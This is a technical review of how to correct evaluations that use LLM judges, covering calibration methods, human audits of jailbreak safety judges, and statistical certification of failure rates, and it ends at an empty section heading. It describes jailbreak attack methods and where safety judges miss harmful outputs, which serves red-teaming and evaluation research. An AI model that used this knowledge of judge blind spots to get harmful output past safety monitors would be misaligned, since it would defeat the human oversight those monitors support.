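Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered MMLU-Pro questions with written reasoning. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked a judge whether the reasoning directly implied the correct answer. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. The benchmark's answer key stood in for human labels, so the true accuracies are known.

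The study had 1,290 usable questions in mathematics and 717 in biology. It used a random third for calibration and the rest for testing. Shared Rogan-Gladen used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were already in service and Gemma were a challenger with no labels of its own. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. Separate Rogan-Gladen used twice that total.

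| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

The next table gives the estimated accuracy gap, Gemma minus Qwen, with 95% intervals. The true gap was +0.003 in mathematics and +0.048 in biology.

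| Subject, judge | Raw scores | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.086 to 0.072) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
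| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

In mathematics the two models were practically tied, but the raw scores and the shared correction both put Qwen clearly ahead. Both intervals for the difference in J included zero, so checking J would not have ruled out sharing the correction. With Mistral Large, the shared correction put Gemma's accuracy 7.3 points too low, and Fiedler's bias formula accounts for 5.4 of those points.

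In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The raw scores also wrongly put Qwen ahead. Mistral Large rated Gemma at 70% when its true accuracy was 77%, and Qwen at 83% when its true accuracy was 72%. Calibrating each model separately with Rogan-Gladen removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

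The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.5% and 74.6%. The same low rate from two companies' judges suggests that something in Gemma's answers was responsible. Perhaps Gemma often reached the right letter through incomplete reasoning. If so, the judge's "no" was a fair reply to the question it was given, but was still scored as an error against the answer key. Family favouritism doesn't explain the result, since Gemma 4 31B underrated the model from its own family.

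PPI++ got the direction right in biology, but it put the gap at 14 or 15 points, and its intervals lay above the true gap in one case and only just reached it in the other. Fiedler links this overestimate to the poor judges, but an unlucky split is more likely, because PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight and relies on the labels instead. Fiedler divided the questions only once, and Gemma may have done unusually well on the calibration third. The Rogan-Gladen interval for Qwen under Mistral Large, which used Qwen's own labels, also missed Qwen's true accuracy. Repeating the study over many random splits would show whether the split was the cause.

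### Equal J is not enough

Fiedler recommends checking J and how much it differs between models before trusting a corrected comparison. A large difference is a warning, but a small one is little evidence that the comparison is sound, because J doesn't measure leniency. Suppose a judge's acceptance rate is 8 points higher for model B than for model A, on both right and wrong answers. Sensitivity is then 8 points higher for B and specificity 8 points lower, so J is the same for both models. But B's raw score is 8 points too high relative to A's, and with a J of 0.70 the shared correction increases that error to 11 points. A judge that favors Markdown would plausibly err in this way when only one of the models uses it.

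Fiedler's additional results on engineering questions were similar. Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 on Gemma and 0.80 on Qwen. The interval for that difference was well away from zero, but the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 21 points ahead when its true lead was 1.2 points. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which requires no extra labels.

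Large errors in two models' estimated accuracies can also cancel when the models are compared. On law questions, Mistral Large's verdicts gave Gemma an accuracy of 72% and Qwen 70%, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. The raw gap between the models was 2.5 points, and the true gap was 2.6. An evaluator who checked only the gap would have concluded that the judge worked well.

Two small models and two judges are too few to show how common these failures are. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that many of 15 judges preferred wordy answers, and that this bias was strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. Shared calibration may therefore be safer with a frontier judge, at least for length bias. The study still recommends testing each judge on each task, because comparisons alone can't separate a model's quality from the judge's preferences about presentation, but a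 few trusted labels can.

Separate calibration isn't always an improvement either. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena over 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the corrected scores did so 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, a better judge, the correction lowered that rate from 86% to 46%, because the calibration set was only 10% of the data and the correction added more error from noise than it removed from bias. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the correction raised the rate from 61% to 75%.

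### When the error rates are only known within bounds

When the calibration set is small, estimates of the judge's error rates are themselves uncertain. If a judge catches four of the five failures in a labelled sample, its measured sensitivity is 0.80, but the true figure could easily be 0.55 or 0.90. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood for this situation. A positive is now a failure, so θ is the failure rate, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that the judge flags.

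The method finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make the observed counts most likely, keeping the last two within set bounds. For the labelled replies, it counts how many fall into each of the four combinations of human label and judge verdict. For the unlabelled replies, it counts how many the judge flagged and how many it passed, and the mixing equation relates these counts to the same three rates.

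Those bounds can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues compute them from the labels as 75% credible intervals. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value, assuming all rates were equally likely before seeing the labels. For a judge that caught four of five failures, the bounds on sensitivity are about 0.52 and 0.89. For one that caught 40 of 50, they narrow to about 0.72 and 0.85.

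Bounds reduce variance but add some bias. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators, roughly the gain from having 10% more labels. A version that groups replies by the judge's confidence and estimates the rates within each group cut the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

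The theory behind the method covers a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. If that value is wrong, the estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator collects. An error in the false positive rate matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5%, it shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. The theory does not cover computing bounds from labels that the method then reuses, though this worked well in the experiments.

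Constrained maximum likelihood also needs separate labels for each model, because the labelled and unlabelled replies have to come from the same model. The experiments estimate only one failure rate at a time. Bounds borrowed from another model could exclude the judge's true error rates, which would bring back the problem of shared calibration in a milder form.

### What the data can check

| Method | Human labels needed | Main assumption | Available check |
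|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | One set, from any model | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model | Label answers from each model and compare both rates |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | One set per model | The judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled answers | Compare the rates across question types or answer lengths |
| PPI++ | A random sample per model | The labelled answers are typical of the rest | Draw them at random, then compare the judge's acceptance rate on both sets |
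| Constrained maximum likelihood | A random sample per model | As for PPI++, and the bounds are not far wrong | Vary the width of the bounds and see whether the estimate moves |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate can also be checked without new labels. Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates can't be right for the data. With q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.80, this happens when the raw score is below 0.20 or above 0.90. The check catches only gross errors. Model B's raw score of 0.591 passes easily, even though the assumed sensitivity is wrong by 8 points.

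Checking the assumption behind shared calibration takes many labels. In the example of models A and B, a sensitivity only 3.4 points lower on B would reverse the ranking. To detect a difference that small, an evaluator would need roughly 700 labelled right answers from each model, and would still miss it about half the time. An evaluator with that many labels for each model has no reason to share a calibration. Fiedler suggests that once a judge has proved stable on a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share a calibration. But a judge has no such record on a new model, and developers usually want to compare new models.

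All four methods also assume that the labels are correct and that the judge's behaviour stays the same after labelling ends. If someone later learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, the judge's specificity falls and every correction based on the old labels overestimates accuracy. The judge's acceptance rate would rise, but it would also rise if the model had improved, so only new labels on recent answers can distinguish the two.

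## Scoring jailbreaks: a human audit of safety judges

New attacks and new models produce new kinds of output, so jailbreak testing regularly uses judges on material their developers didn't check them on. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for thousands of such outputs and compared them with the verdicts of four safety judges. They concluded that the judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip". The result holds, but only for a much narrower set of outputs than the title suggests.

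Here a positive is a harmful output.

### How good safety judges looked before

Judges did better in earlier tests. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran four safety judges on 100 human-labelled outputs, half of them harmful. WildGuard was right 93% of the time, Llama Guard 3 92%, the HarmBench classifier 83% and ShieldGemma 70%. The HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to recognise harmful outputs, comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

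Eiras and colleagues then had another model rewrite the outputs in new styles. A person who labelled the rewritten versions gave almost exactly the same labels as before, but the judges' labels changed more. When the outputs read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones (18 of 50), up from 12% (6 of 50).

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier on the 596 outputs in its own validation set. It judged 90% of them correctly, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a precision of 0.84. Gao also prompted three small general-purpose models to act as judges. Their precision was similar (0.81 to 0.94), but their sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Gao did not tune the prompt, so its wording may explain some of the harmful outputs they missed. Harmless text placed around a harmful output also reversed the prompted judges' verdicts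 far more often than the classifier's.

### Five attacks, four models and 6,642 labels

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests at random and put them to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attack methods:

- repeating the plain request
- an automated search for text to add to the request
- a similar search guided by a judge's scores
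- mass sampling, with up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request
- rewriting of the request by a second model

The paper counts four attacks in one place and five in another, perhaps because the plain request also serves as the baseline.

The fine-tuned judge from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, first scored each output from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the outputs that scored above 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues reasoned that most jailbreak attempts fail, so labelling the rest would use up the budget on obvious refusals.

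The labellers rated each output on a five-level scale:

1. explicit refusal
2. indirect refusal
3. partial compliance
4. compliance with reservations
5. full compliance

Levels 3 to 5 counted as harmful. The labellers looked for an attempt to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 outputs itself, and workers on the labelling platform Labelbox labelled another 4,272 after passing a ten-item quiz. The team checked 90 of the workers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the output was harmful. Labelling mistakes at that rate could not explain judges that are wrong nearly half the time.

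Some of the paper's figures conflict. The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, so the figure of 6,442 elsewhere is probably a typo. The paper also describes the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give the reverse. The counts are probably right, because the paper says that the number of outputs falls from level 1 to level 5. Levels 1 and 2 must then contain at least two fifths of the outputs, which rules out a harmful share of 78%. StrongREJECT's precision on this material was therefore only about 22%.

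### Close to chance

For the main test, the team cut the data to 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. The four judges tested (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) had an average accuracy of 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. On a balanced set, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus one, so their average J was 0.14 or 0.06. Gao's figures imply a J of about 0.81 for the HarmBench classifier on its validation set.

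A judge can look bad merely because its threshold is in the wrong place, so Schwinn and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs ranged from 0.48 for the judge-guided search to 0.64 for the unguided one, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

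Accuracy varied with the attack, the tested model and the subject of the request. On plain requests, for instance, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama's outputs and 58% for the larger Gemma's. Outputs from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Some of the variation is probably noise, because each combination of model and attack has only about 137 outputs, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about eight points.

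### Judges that are wrong together

If the judges made unrelated mistakes, their agreement would be a useful sign that a verdict was right. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a concordance score:

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that label an output harmful, and H is the binary entropy, which is highest when the judges split evenly. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0.

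The team averaged this score over the outputs for each request and compared it with the judges' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. The judges' average scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings either.

The paper also tests how strongly the judges' errors overlap by measuring one judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three all got wrong. If errors were independent, this would match that judge's overall accuracy. One judge's accuracy fell from 0.54 overall to 0.17 on these outputs, and another's from 0.59 to 0.30. A panel of these judges would therefore repeat many of its members' mistakes.

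### What the coin flip measures

The filtering step makes these results hard to generalise. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 harmless outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge passes and 100 are awkward cases that one judge gets right half the time. That judge's specificity across all 1,000 outputs is 95%. If people label only the outputs flagged by a second judge, and the second judge flags only awkward cases, they will measure the first judge's specificity as 50%, which is correct for the outputs they labelled but not for everything the attack produced.

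Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a blood test is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men who score below it, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* adds that verifying only the positives makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. StrongREJECT is an extreme case because it flagged every output in the sample, so its sensitivity there is 100% and its specificity is zero, whatever they would be across all outputs. The audit can't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed.

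Judges have done much better on samples that no single judge had filtered. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 400 human-labelled outputs, including refusals, from five attack methods. The HarmBench classifier, which did so badly in the audit, was right 88.3% of the time. A version of StrongREJECT that prompts a general model with a rubric was right 89.5% of the time. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was right 92.3% of the time, but its developers had also created the dataset.

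The lack of easy refusals doesn't fully explain the poor results either. Mu's other dataset contains 330 outputs, none of them refusals, and 22% are harmful, the same share as in Schwinn and colleagues' sample. One of the weaker judges, from JailbreakBench, had 85.5% accuracy and 64.7% precision on it, which implies about 82% accuracy on a balanced sample. The comparison isn't exact, because all 330 outputs came from one model, GPT-4o mini, and most of Mu's judges ran on a recent 27-billion-parameter model. But it suggests that much of the audit's difficulty came from using a judge to choose the outputs, since outputs that fool one judge are likely to fool others.

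In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Their judge combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini and agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 outputs, many of which it had judged safe. The team re-examined every disagreement between the judge and the human labels but not the agreements. This probably raised the agreement rate a little, since it could not reveal cases where both were wrong.

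The coin-flip claim is therefore roughly right about using one of these four judges for a second opinion on outputs that StrongREJECT has flagged, but wrong about safety judges in general. The narrower failure still matters because, when a single flag in 10,000 attempts is enough to count a request as broken, the final result depends on the kind of output the audit sampled.

### How many flags make a jailbreak

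Schwinn and colleagues propose multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge marks an attack as successful on 80% of requests and only 22% of those marks are correct, the corrected rate is about 18%. In one of their comparisons, this correction moved mass sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest.

Multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision makes sense if the evaluator has one flagged output per request. At 22% precision, that output has a 22% chance of being harmful. With ten flagged outputs and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. Mass sampling can produce many flagged outputs for the same request, so the multiplication may understate its success rate. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

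Assuming independence overstates the evidence from repeated flags, because a request that causes one false alarm often causes more. Suppose precision is 2% on half of the requests and 42% on the rest, which still averages 22%. The chance that at least one of ten flags is correct is then 18% for the first group and over 99% for the second, an average of about 59%. If the judge's flags were always right on 22% of requests and always wrong on the others, ten flags would give the same 22% chance as one.

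A safety judge's precision can be about 2% on some requests. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran a mass-sampling attack on a small Qwen model and scored four million outputs with two judges, the HarmBench classifier and the much smaller Granite Guardian. Biroli then labelled 500 outputs by hand and set aside 37 unclear ones. After weighting, 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 labelled outputs that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. An evaluator who gets ten flags on one of these requests therefore still knows little about whether the model is safe.

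### Why the misses remain

Multiplying the reported rate by precision removes the false alarms and leaves the share of outputs that are harmful and flagged. To include the harmful outputs that the judge missed, the evaluator also has to divide by sensitivity:

true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity

In the invented jailbreak test, the judge's 1,000 verdicts gave a jailbreak success rate of 17%, when the true rate was 10%. Multiplying 17% by the judge's precision of 0.47 gives 8%, and dividing that by its sensitivity of 0.80 gives the true rate of 10%.

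Gao also recommends the precision correction but notes that it doesn't fix low sensitivity. In Gao's published counts, people labelled 270 of the 596 outputs harmful, a true rate of 45.3%.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Reported rate | After precision correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
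| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses very little. For the other three judges, it lowers estimates that were already too low.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges sort the same 900 outputs into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the outputs, but it labeled none as compliance. The reference judge labeled 128 as compliance, of which Llama labeled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals. Their high agreement came from the many clear refusals. Using Llama as the judge would give an attack success rate of zero, and a precision correction would not change that. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of outputs in each class, which takes no extra work and would have exposed this failure.

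Misses matter most when a judge passes nearly everything. In Biroli's data, Granite flagged 4.4% of the outputs, and correcting for precision reduces this to about 0.6%. But 3 of the 96 labelled outputs that both judges had passed were also harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million outputs, so at that rate they would have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 that at least one judge caught. The true rate would then be about 3.7%, much closer to the raw 4.4% than to the corrected 0.6%. Three outputs are very few to extrapolate from, but even the low end of Biroli's 95% interval gives a true rate of about 1.7%, nearly three times the corrected figure.

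The judge on the security leaderboard also errs towards misses, wrongly flagging only 2.3% of harmless outputs but missing 23.6% of harmful ones. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject such as chemistry or cybersecurity. At the judge's error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and not count as universal. The published number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably too low, although misses may be rarer for the strongest jailbreaks, which tend to get fuller answers.

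Dividing by sensitivity requires a human-labelled sample that includes outputs the judge passed and resembles the outputs in the real test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured its panel of judges on 859 human-labelled outputs. The panel passed 16.4% of the harmful outputs and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. With those error rates, it should flag at least 37.9% of outputs in any test, even if none are harmful. But in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of outputs under attack and 11.08% without an attack.

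The error rates therefore can't apply to the benchmark's outputs, unless 37.9% is really the share of flags that were wrong. The harmless outputs in the labelled sample were probably much harder to judge than those in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise, and they grade each model against a reference model instead. That comparison is fair only if the panel makes similar errors on both models.

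### Leaving out the hard requests

Schwinn and colleagues also released two datasets. One of them, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 of their 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. This raises average accuracy to 70%, which is still a J of only 0.40. The team chose these requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new outputs may be lower.

Removing requests that are hard to judge makes scores easier to trust but changes what they measure. Suppose a model complies with 10% of the 41 easily judged requests and 40% of the other 59. Its true compliance rate on the full set is about 28%, but its rate on ReliableBench would be 10% even with a perfect judge. The omitted requests are probably not a random sample, because judging difficulty varied by subject. A developer who relied on the smaller set could miss a serious weakness in a subject that judges handle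 badly, and a model could improve its score without becoming safer on the omitted requests. ReliableBench is reasonable for comparing attacks on the requests it contains, but a release decision would still require people to label outputs from the other 59.

JudgeStressTest collects 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. A new judge's score on it doesn't measure its accuracy in ordinary use, because the outputs were chosen because other judges failed on them. But the dataset could help an evaluator choose an additional judge, since one that does well both there and on an ordinary sample probably doesn't make the same mistakes as the other four.

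## Certifying a model's failure rate when the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it fails less than 10% of the time. A failure rate of 9%, after correcting for the judge's errors, doesn't prove that the model meets this limit, because the true rate could still be 12%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for this decision that accounts for both the judge's errors and uncertainty about how common they are.

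Here a positive is a failed output. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is its sensitivity, and its false positive rate (FPR) is one minus its specificity.

### The test and its threshold

The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at least α, the release limit, and certifies the model only if the data make that implausible. A Type-I error certifies a model that fails too often, so a dangerous model is released. A Type-II error denies certification to a model that meets the limit, which delays a sound product or forces its developer to pay for more testing. The test aims to keep the chance of a Type-I error below a chosen significance level, usually 5%, but sets no limit on the chance of a Type-II error.

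In most of the data, the developer sees only the share of outputs that the judge flags. By the mixing equation, a judge would flag the outputs of a model exactly at the limit at the rate

α' = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α

As long as TPR exceeds FPR, the model's failure rate is below α exactly when its flagged rate is below α'. The measured rate has to be lower still, because chance could have produced a favourable result. At 5% significance, the critical value is

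c = α' − 1.645 × √[α'(1 − α')/n_J + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

The developer estimates TPR from n₁ human-labelled failures and FPR from n₀ human-labelled acceptable outputs, and the judge alone labels another n_J outputs. Each term under the root is a source of variance:

- α'(1 − α')/n_J is the sampling noise in the judge's flagged rate.
- α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ is the uncertainty about TPR. The factor α² makes it small when the limit is low, since few outputs of a model at the limit are failures.
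- (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ is the uncertainty about FPR, which keeps nearly its full weight because most outputs are acceptable.

Suppose the failure rate limit is 10%, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, and there are 10,000 judge labels, 100 human-labelled failures and 400 human-labelled acceptable outputs. Then α' = 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18. The three variances are 0.000015, 0.000009 and 0.000182, so the standard error is 0.0144 and the critical value is 0.18 − 1.645 × 0.0144 = 0.156. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than about 15.6% of its outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of (0.156 − 0.10)/0.80, or about 7%. A model that fails 7% of the time therefore has only an even chance of passing, while one that fails 5% of the time passes about 87% of the time.

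About 88% of the variance comes from estimating FPR. Even with unlimited judge labels, the corresponding true rate would rise only from 7.0% to 7.2%. Having people label 1,600 acceptable outputs instead of 400 would raise it to 8.3%. Lee and colleagues derived a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget between the two classes once a small pilot has been run. Similar reasoning here leads to nine acceptable outputs for every failure, but changing the example's split to 450 acceptable outputs and 50 failures would add only 0.1 percentage points.

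### When human labels alone do better

The developer could ignore the judge and test the human labels directly. Feng and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the judge-based test has the lower Type-II error only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

where R is the model's true failure rate. In the example, with R at 7%, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 1.40, so the judge makes the test worse. With 500 randomly chosen outputs and no judge, the model would pass if people found failures in fewer than 7.8% of them. A model that fails 5% of the time would then pass more than 99% of the time, compared with 87% for the judge-based test. With TPR still at 0.90, the judge's FPR would have to fall to about 4% before it helped.

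The judge is least useful when failures are rare, which is the usual situation in safety testing. Human labels give a more precise estimate as failures become rarer, but the uncertainty about the judge's FPR doesn't shrink. If the limit were 1% instead of 10%, the critical value in the example would be 8.3%, which is below the judge's 10% FPR, so even a model that never failed would pass only about 13% of the time. Giving that model an even chance of passing would take roughly 6,300 human-labelled acceptable outputs. The same model would always pass a test that used 500 human labels and no judge.

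The example is also odd because a random sample of 500 outputs from a model that fails 7% of the time would contain about 35 failures, not 100. The extra failures would have to come from other models or from a sample chosen to contain more of them. Being able to reuse labels from other models is the best practical reason to prefer the judge-based test, but it carries the same risk as the shared calibration that Fiedler tested on MMLU-Pro.

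### The oracle gap

Feng and colleagues also consider an "oracle" version of the test, in which the developer knows TPR and FPR exactly. The two calibration terms disappear, and with enough judge labels the oracle certifies any model below the limit. They call the difference between this ideal and the practical test the oracle gap. Here is its size in the example, along with the result for PPI++, which uses the judge to adjust an estimate from human labels:

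| Test, with a 10% limit | True failure rate at which a model has an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 9.2% |
| PPI++ | 8.3% |
| Human labels alone | 7.8% |
| Judge-based test | 7.0% |

The figures for PPI++ and human labels alone assume that the 500 labelled outputs are a random sample from the tested model.

One way to narrow the gap is to restrict TPR and FPR to a plausible range. This reduced Type-II error in Feng and colleagues' experiments, particularly when there were fewer than 50 human labels. But their tight ranges were set within 1% to 5% of the judge's true TPR and FPR, which a real evaluator would not know. If a range excludes the true value, the test can certify unsafe models too often. Shen and colleagues follow up on this idea with constrained maximum likelihood, which computes the ranges from the labels instead.

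### Experiments on toxicity and safety

Feng and colleagues ran the test on simulated data and three public datasets, with 1,000 trials per setting. On Jigsaw (user comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), they certified two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, as classifiers, and counted each wrong classification as a failure. On SafeRLHF, which contains human safety labels for responses from Alpaca-7B, they counted each unsafe response as a failure. The judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

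The results largely matched the theory. Type-I error stayed at about 5% or below on all three datasets. The judge-based test clearly beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but did worse than them when the judge was poor. In a simulation with TPR fixed at 0.95, its advantage was gone by an FPR of 0.50. PPI and its variants usually had lower Type-II error than the judge-based test, though neither they nor the judge-based test matched the oracle. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test reveals the judge's error rates, which helps a developer choose a judge. That is a fair reason to compute the rates, but a developer can compute them and still base the release decision on PPI++.

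On Jigsaw, two judges with different prompts had to agree before an output counted as a failure. The paper reports that this raised TPR and lowered FPR compared with single prompts. The rise in TPR is surprising, since the pair misses every failure that either judge misses.

These experiments are a reasonable check of the formula but a weak guide to certifying a frontier model. The classifiers failed often (one was wrong on 41% of tweets), whereas a safety evaluator usually wants to certify that failures are rare. In each experiment, the calibration set and the judged set came from the same dataset, so the experiments never tested what happens when the judge's error rates change.

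### Does the 5% hold in small samples?

The paper claims "finite-sample Type-I error control" in its abstract, but its theorem bounds the error by 5% plus a remainder proportional to 1/√n_J + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀. In the worked example, that sum is 0.16, and the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it. The remainder vanishes only as all three samples grow, so the guarantee is asymptotic, as expected when the threshold uses a value (1.645) from the normal distribution.

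Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the calibration set has fewer than five labels. It can also be poor with much larger sets. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and the calibration set contains ten failures and 4,000 acceptable outputs. The judge has an 11% chance of catching all ten failures. The estimated TPR is then 1, so the term TPR(1 − TPR) is zero and the formula includes no uncertainty about the TPR. With an FPR of 1% and 10,000 judge labels, the critical value would be 10.3%. The judge would flag only 8.9% of the outputs of a model that fails exactly 10% of the time, so that model would almost certainly pass. Its overall chance of a false certificate is about 11%, more than twice the intended 5%.

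Lee and colleagues' confidence interval avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimate of the judge's accuracy. In this example, this adjustment would cut the false-certificate rate to below 3%. For a guarantee at any sample size, a developer could use Clopper-Pearson bounds, which come directly from the binomial distribution. Splitting the 5% equally among bounds on TPR, FPR and the flagged rate would give a valid but strict test. In the original example, the judge would have to flag just under 14% of outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 4.7% instead of 7%.

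*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies Clopper-Pearson bounds to the share of attacks a guardrail misses, and corrects for trying several judge prompts. If a guardrail misses none of 100 test attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. If the developer picked its prompt from 20 candidates using the same 100 attacks, the bound rises to 5.8%.

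The theorem also describes an average over possible calibration sets, so a developer who draws an unlucky set and reuses it could issue a series of bad certificates. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the classifier that was wrong on 41% of tweets was tested against a limit of 30%. In a calibration set of 25 tweets, the judge flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications, for an estimated FPR of 0.53. Three other sets of 25 gave estimates of 0, 0.08 and 0.16. The high estimate raised α' to 67%, so the classifier passed with a flagged rate of 45%.

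Comparing the flagged rate with the estimated FPR would have revealed the problem, because the flagged rate was lower. Human labels alone can also mislead by chance. In another set of 25, only three classifications were wrong, and the test without the judge certified the same classifier.

Mistakes in the human labels can also lead to false certificates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that, with such mistakes, the judge's estimated error rates measure its agreement with the annotator. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time and annotators miss a fifth of its failures, independently of the judge's errors. The judge then correctly flags some failures that annotators labeled acceptable, which inflates the estimated FPR and raises the threshold. In the worked example, the model would pass about 27% of the time instead of 5%. A test on 500 human labels alone would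 pass it about 40% of the time.

### A certificate voided by an attack

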